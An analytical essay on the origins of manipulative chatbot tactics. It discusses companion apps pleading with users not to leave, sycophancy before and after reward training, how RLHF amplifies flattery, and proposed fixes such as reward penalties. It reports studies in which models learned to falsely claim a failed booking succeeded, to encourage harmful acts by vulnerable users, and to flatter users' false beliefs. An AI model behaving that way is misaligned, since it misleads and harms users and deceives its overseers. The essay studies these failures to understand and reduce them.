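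Attracting clicks isn't necessarily manipulation. The tests recorded whether people clicked, but not whether they were glad they had. A headline for a moving story and an empty tease could therefore both win by making readers curious. To show that clickbait has the function of manipulating readers, we would need evidence that publishers kept it because people clicked even when the article wasn't worth reading. That seems likely for a site that earns money from advertisements next to poor articles. It is less clear for Upworthy, whose staff at least looked for material they considered meaningful.

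Publishers that copied Upworthy because of its success also selected the formula, even if they ran no tests. The curiosity gap has a selected function in their headlines if it contributed to that success. If Upworthy's stories instead spread because of their subjects or Facebook's rankings, the gap was incidental, and copying it gave it no function. Adopting the style only because it was fashionable gave the gap no function either.

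A writer on a small website who reinvents the formula without any click figures hasn't selected anything. Her headlines also lack a function in Origgi and Sperber's wider sense, unless she wrote them because earlier headlines, or her own teasing in conversation, had succeeded. Her readers may be as disappointed as Upworthy's, but their clicks don't explain why she wrote the headlines.

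## Where the manipulative tactics of trained AI systems come from

A language model that has only learned to predict text is much like a writer without click figures. It has learned many manipulative phrases from human writing, but nobody has yet adjusted it according to how its own phrases affect readers. Developers then train most chatbots further, making the outputs that people prefer more likely. A manipulative tactic could come from either stage, and which one it comes from affects whether the tactic has a function and how developers could remove it.

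### Chatbots that plead with users to stay

Companion apps provide chatbots that act as a friend or partner. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps of this kind reply when a user says goodbye. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and had four exchanges with the companion. The researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand.

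Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 374 of 1,000 answers, or about 37%. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this. In about a fifth of the manipulative answers, the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it. One example was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

To test whether these tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion replied with an ordinary farewell or one of five messages taken from the apps, and people could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and the reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

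| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Complaint about an unanswered question | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Wish to say one more thing | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

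The plea kept people chatting, and their anger partly explained why. The guilt they reported didn't, so the plea apparently didn't work by making them feel guilty. About half of those who wrote back after the plea were simply polite. The most effective answer, by a wide margin, was for the chatbot to say it had one more thing to tell the user before they left, which creates a curiosity gap as some headlines do.

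The experiments can't explain why the apps use such tactics, because the researchers decided which message each person got. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the cause is how companies train their models, the instructions developers give them, or something else. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, and on Character.ai, users create the characters. A clingy character may therefore plead because somebody described it as clingy, and it may be popular because other users enjoy the drama. That would be cultural selection among characters, and it could make pleas common on an app regardless of how the model was trained. To learn about the effect of training, researchers have to give every version of a model the same character to play.

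### Three origins and how to tell them apart

Even when the character is the same, a plea could have three origins. One is the human text the model learned from in pretraining. People beg each other not to leave in novels, letters and online forums, and a model that predicts what a lonely companion would say next may well continue in the same way. In the reply where the chatbot grabs the user by the arm, for example, the gesture appears between asterisks, as people write it in online role-play. A chatbot has no hands, so the form almost certainly came from human writing. Sharing such an arbitrary detail suggests copying, just as it would if twenty shops had the same misspelling.

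A plea could also come from the model's own learned tendencies. In experiments with chains of language models, a model could keep altering text in one direction. A model that has learned to sound warm and to keep conversations going might combine these habits and plead when a user says goodbye, even if pleas were rare in its training text. This is the closest a language model comes to what people do when they reconstruct a half-remembered form.

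The remaining possibility is that reward training, the stage that makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, strengthened the plea because it scored well. A company might score replies by how long users keep chatting. The scores might also come from raters, people who compare replies for the developer and may like a companion that sounds attached to its user.

The simplest test is to compare a model before and after reward training, if researchers have access to the earlier version. They could also train two copies of one model on the same conversations, rewarding one for minutes of chatting and the other for accuracy. Or they could keep rewarding minutes but simulate users who leave no matter what the chatbot says, so that pleading earns no extra reward. If reward strengthened the plea, it should be rarer before reward training and become more common only when the model is rewarded for minutes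 and pleading keeps users chatting. If the plea has either of the other origins, it should be present before reward training and persist both when the model is rewarded for accuracy and when pleading has no effect on users.

These tests are much better at identifying the effect of reward than at showing whether a tactic was inherited from the training text or came from the model's own tendencies. To tell those two apart, someone would have to train a model on text without pleas and see whether it still produced them, which is expensive. De Freitas and colleagues could see only the finished apps' replies. Most of the evidence about origins concerns another tactic, sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't.

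### Flattery before and after reward training

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that large models at the AI company Anthropic agreed with users even before reward training. They gave each model a short biography of a user who stated an opinion, for instance about language research, then asked for the model's view. Larger models agreed with the user much more often than smaller ones, and the amount of reward training made little difference. The researchers found this worrying but perhaps unsurprising, since the internet is full of conversations between people who share the same views.

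A year later the blogger nostalgebraist got a different result with OpenAI's models, in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*. On one of the same sets of questions, two of OpenAI's base models, which had only been through pretraining, favoured the user's opinion about 54% of the time, where 50% would show no preference. Larger base models did so no more than smaller ones. Two models that OpenAI had trained further were clearly sycophantic. Changing the scoring method or the exact end of the prompt made hardly any difference, so neither explains why the result differed from the 2022 one. A reader suggested that a base model will agree in some contexts and argue in others, because people agree on some websites and argue on others. If that is right, how much a base model flatters depends heavily on its training text and on how researchers put the question.

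The effect of reward training also differs between kinds of sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) followed one of the models from the 2022 study through reward training. The model increasingly tailored its feedback on a piece of work to the user's opinion of it, and its answers to the user's beliefs, but how often it repeated users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

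Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base models to finished products, on multiple-choice questions. They inserted a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before some questions. A model that is nearly certain of its answer can shift a long way towards B without choosing it, so they measured the size of the shift as well as whether the answer changed.

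All four base models already moved towards the claim, and they moved further when it came from a professor than from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". This deference therefore comes from pretraining. But a sentence that only mentioned B as one of the options had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim, so much of the apparent respect for experts may be a general tendency to repeat whatever the prompt contains.

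When base models had answered correctly and the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", they usually abandoned a fifth or less of those answers. Every version with further training abandoned more than its base model did at the same level of certainty. On the questions where they were least certain, the finished models abandoned over half of their correct answers. Models changed their answers even more often when the user named another answer, and several of the finished models then did so about as often when they were nearly certain as when they were not.

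Yao and colleagues' results don't support a general rule that reward training causes models to give way. Between pretraining and reward training, developers usually have a model imitate example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In one family, Tülu-3, the model gave way most after this stage, and later training on people's preferences reduced the problem. In another, OLMo-2, the problem grew at every stage. Supervised fine-tuning may increase it because the example conversations contain many apologies to dissatisfied users, or because a model that learns to follow instructions starts to treat objections as instructions. It isn't clear from the study which explanation is right. The results do show that a test of reward training's effect needs the version of the model from immediately before that training, because a comparison with the base model also includes the effects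 of any training in between.

Yao and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed largely because some measured whether models defer to a claim in the prompt and others measured whether they give in to an objection. This explains much of the disagreement, but not why nostalgebraist and Ethan Perez's team disagreed, since both put the user's opinion in the prompt. The main experiments also used fairly small models and recorded only the letter each model chose, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

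### How reward makes a tactic more common

The usual form of reward training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict these judgements, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this should do to any given behaviour. Let z be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, let r be the answer's reward, and let β be how strongly training favours high rewards. In the ideal case, for any one prompt:

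change in the share of answers with the behaviour = Cov(z, e^(βr)) / mean of e^(βr)

The covariance and the mean are calculated for the model before reward training. This is the covariance term of the Price equation, with e^(βr) in place of the number of copies and no alteration term. Ideal reward training is therefore equivalent to selection among the answers the model would already have given.

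Suppose a companion model pleads at 10% of goodbyes, pleas score one point more than ordinary farewells, and β is 1.1. Each plea then has about three times the weight of an ordinary farewell. Dividing the covariance, 0.18, by the mean weight, 1.2, gives a rise of 15 percentage points, so the share of pleas becomes 25%. If the model never pleads, the share stays at zero whatever the reward. The tactic therefore comes from pretraining and the model's own tendencies, and reward determines how common it becomes.

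Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour flattery. They took factual questions in which the user expressed a false belief, and for each one had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that flattery will increase more when the person who asks a question also rates the answers.

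They then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from grew, flattery increased on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. The model itself never changed, so these shifts came only from selecting among its answers. This comes close to the test of changing the reward while holding the data fixed, except that the two groups contained different questions. Scoring answers to the same questions with two opposed rewards would rule out the questions themselves as the cause of the difference.

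An earlier experiment comes closer to removing the payoff. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in most settings. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to claim the booking had gone through. In another, the model acted as a therapy chatbot and learned to encourage users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.

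In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then had only some users give good ratings for encouragement. Even when these made up just 2% of users, the trained model encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible, but the model still singled them out when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. Success with users is therefore a much better explanation than the model drawing on stories about con men. Other language models played the users, though, and the researchers chose what they would reward. The experiment shows that reward can produce such tactics, but not how often real users would reward them.

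*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides less clear evidence. El and Zou trained models to win customers, voters and readers. For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 electronic products, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign statements and social media posts, and report that harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons. Disinformation in the Qwen model's posts, for example, rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, but in the Llama model's posts it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

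In the sales task, misrepresentation rose more in Qwen than in Llama, though Llama's sales improved more. Training on preferred pitches took Qwen's misrepresentation from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches, but the trained model beat the original in only 50.1% of comparisons. Llama's pitches won about 56% of the time after training, and its misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.4%. If Qwen's false claims spread because customers fell for them, we would expect Qwen to have sold more. Further training can also weaken a model's earlier safety training, so false claims might increase without improving sales. Training a copy of the model on randomly chosen pitches would help to settle this. Real people also preferred the pitches of one trained Llama model, in 520 of 925 comparisons. Those pitches were evidently more persuasive, but the false claims may not be the reason.

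The best-known case outside the laboratory is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other rewards that kept flattery in check. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in A/B tests liked it. User approval thus favoured flattery twice, first through the ratings used in training and again when OpenAI chose the new version over the old one. Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin but welcomed the second as much more in-depth. The second is still a company's diagnosis of its own product, and outsiders can't check it by rerunning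 the training without the new reward.

### What function training gives a tactic

If a companion model pleads as often before it is trained on people's reactions as it does afterwards, that training has not given the plea a function. The plea may still have the cultural function that pleading has among people. People have presumably kept pleading with departing partners partly because it sometimes persuades them to stay, and they have written down many such pleas. A model trained on this writing and put into an app arguably continues the practice, so on Origgi and Sperber's account its pleas would share that function.

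A chatbot's plea for its user to stay inherits its function from the writing the model learned it from. Novelists and role-players keep inventing clingy lovers because audiences enjoy them, whether or not pleading ever kept anyone from leaving. If the model learned the plea from their work, its function would be to entertain people, and delaying the goodbye would be a side effect. The chatbot that grabs its user by the arm seems to be an example.

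A plea that arises only from the model's own tendencies resembles a stock notice whose success has no effect on whether it keeps being used. The plea may delay thousands of goodbyes, but it wouldn't be there because an earlier plea had delayed one.

If reward training strengthened the plea because it worked, the plea has a function on Origgi and Sperber's account, and it also meets the stricter condition of having done better than its rivals. Its function is whatever effect earned the reward. If the company rewarded time spent chatting, the plea's function is to keep people in the chat. If raters rated it highly because it sounded affectionate, its function is to please raters, and its effect on a lonely user is incidental. Flattery can have the function of manipulating people if it earned good ratings by making people feel that their false beliefs were confirmed, but an agreeable answer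 that earned good ratings by being correct has no such function, even if it sounds the same.

Reward training usually works through gradient updates, small calculated changes to the numbers inside a single model. No models multiply or die out, so an update looks more like biased transformation than selection. But as with the writer who changes her habits after looking at her click counts, the answer depends on what we count. Training on the preferred pitch and discarding the other is selection if we count replies, but transformation if we count successive versions of the model, since each is an altered copy of the last. An update can also change replies to prompts that never came up in training, which choosing among existing replies can't do. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often appeared in others. None of this makes much difference to function,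 because earlier successes still caused the later replies, as Origgi and Sperber require, and the lower-scoring replies are the rivals that Garson requires. Only someone who thinks functions need a population of separate, reproducing things would have to deny that a gradient update can confer one.

A model's intentions are harder to establish than the function of its replies. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning before answering, the models nearly always defended harmful advice as good for the user. Researchers have found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrived at its answer, so we can't tell from it alone whether the models were misguided or manipulative. The function of the advice is the same either way, because training kept it for the approval it got from vulnerable users.

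### Changing the data or changing the reward

If a model inherited its pleas from human text, developers should be able to reduce them by removing pleading dialogues from the pretraining text or adding examples of companions who say goodbye gracefully. If the pleas come from the model's own tendencies, removing examples of pleading won't be enough, because the model will rebuild the tactic from other habits. Developers would have to change whatever taught it those habits. For the Tülu-3 model that gave way when users objected, they would start with the example conversations it was trained on.

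If the reward causes the manipulation, changing the training data should help little as long as the reward stays the same. Williams and colleagues tried two such changes. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the total, and the harmful behaviour decreased only a little. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users still gave bad ratings when they heard about errors, so other ways of not mentioning the error still earned more reward. Safety tests could also mislead developers about whether such remedies work. After training with the added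 safety examples, models scored better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, although the therapy chatbot still gave harmful advice.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops flattery from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the example of the companion, the right penalty for a plea is one point, which cancels its advantage and leaves the share of pleas at 10%. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this correction in training, but they report that a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reduced flattery when a program picked the highest-scoring of several answers. Any such penalty requires a reliable way to detect flattery, because training will favour the subtler kinds if the detector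 misses them.

A penalty that only cancels the advantage of pleas leaves them at the 10% the model had before reward training. Removing those too would take a larger penalty or different data. Because a large enough penalty could suppress a tactic of any origin, fixing the problem with a new reward is only weak evidence that the old reward caused it. The evidence is stronger if the tactic keeps coming back after developers clean the data but leave the reward unchanged.

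For companion apps, the choice of a new reward also matters. A company that rewarded users' continued use of the app over several months, instead of minutes of chatting, might well see fewer pleas, since people who read the plea said they would be more likely to stop using the app. But the promise of one more thing to say kept people chatting longest and made them no more likely to want to quit, so it could persist under the new reward or even replace the pleas.
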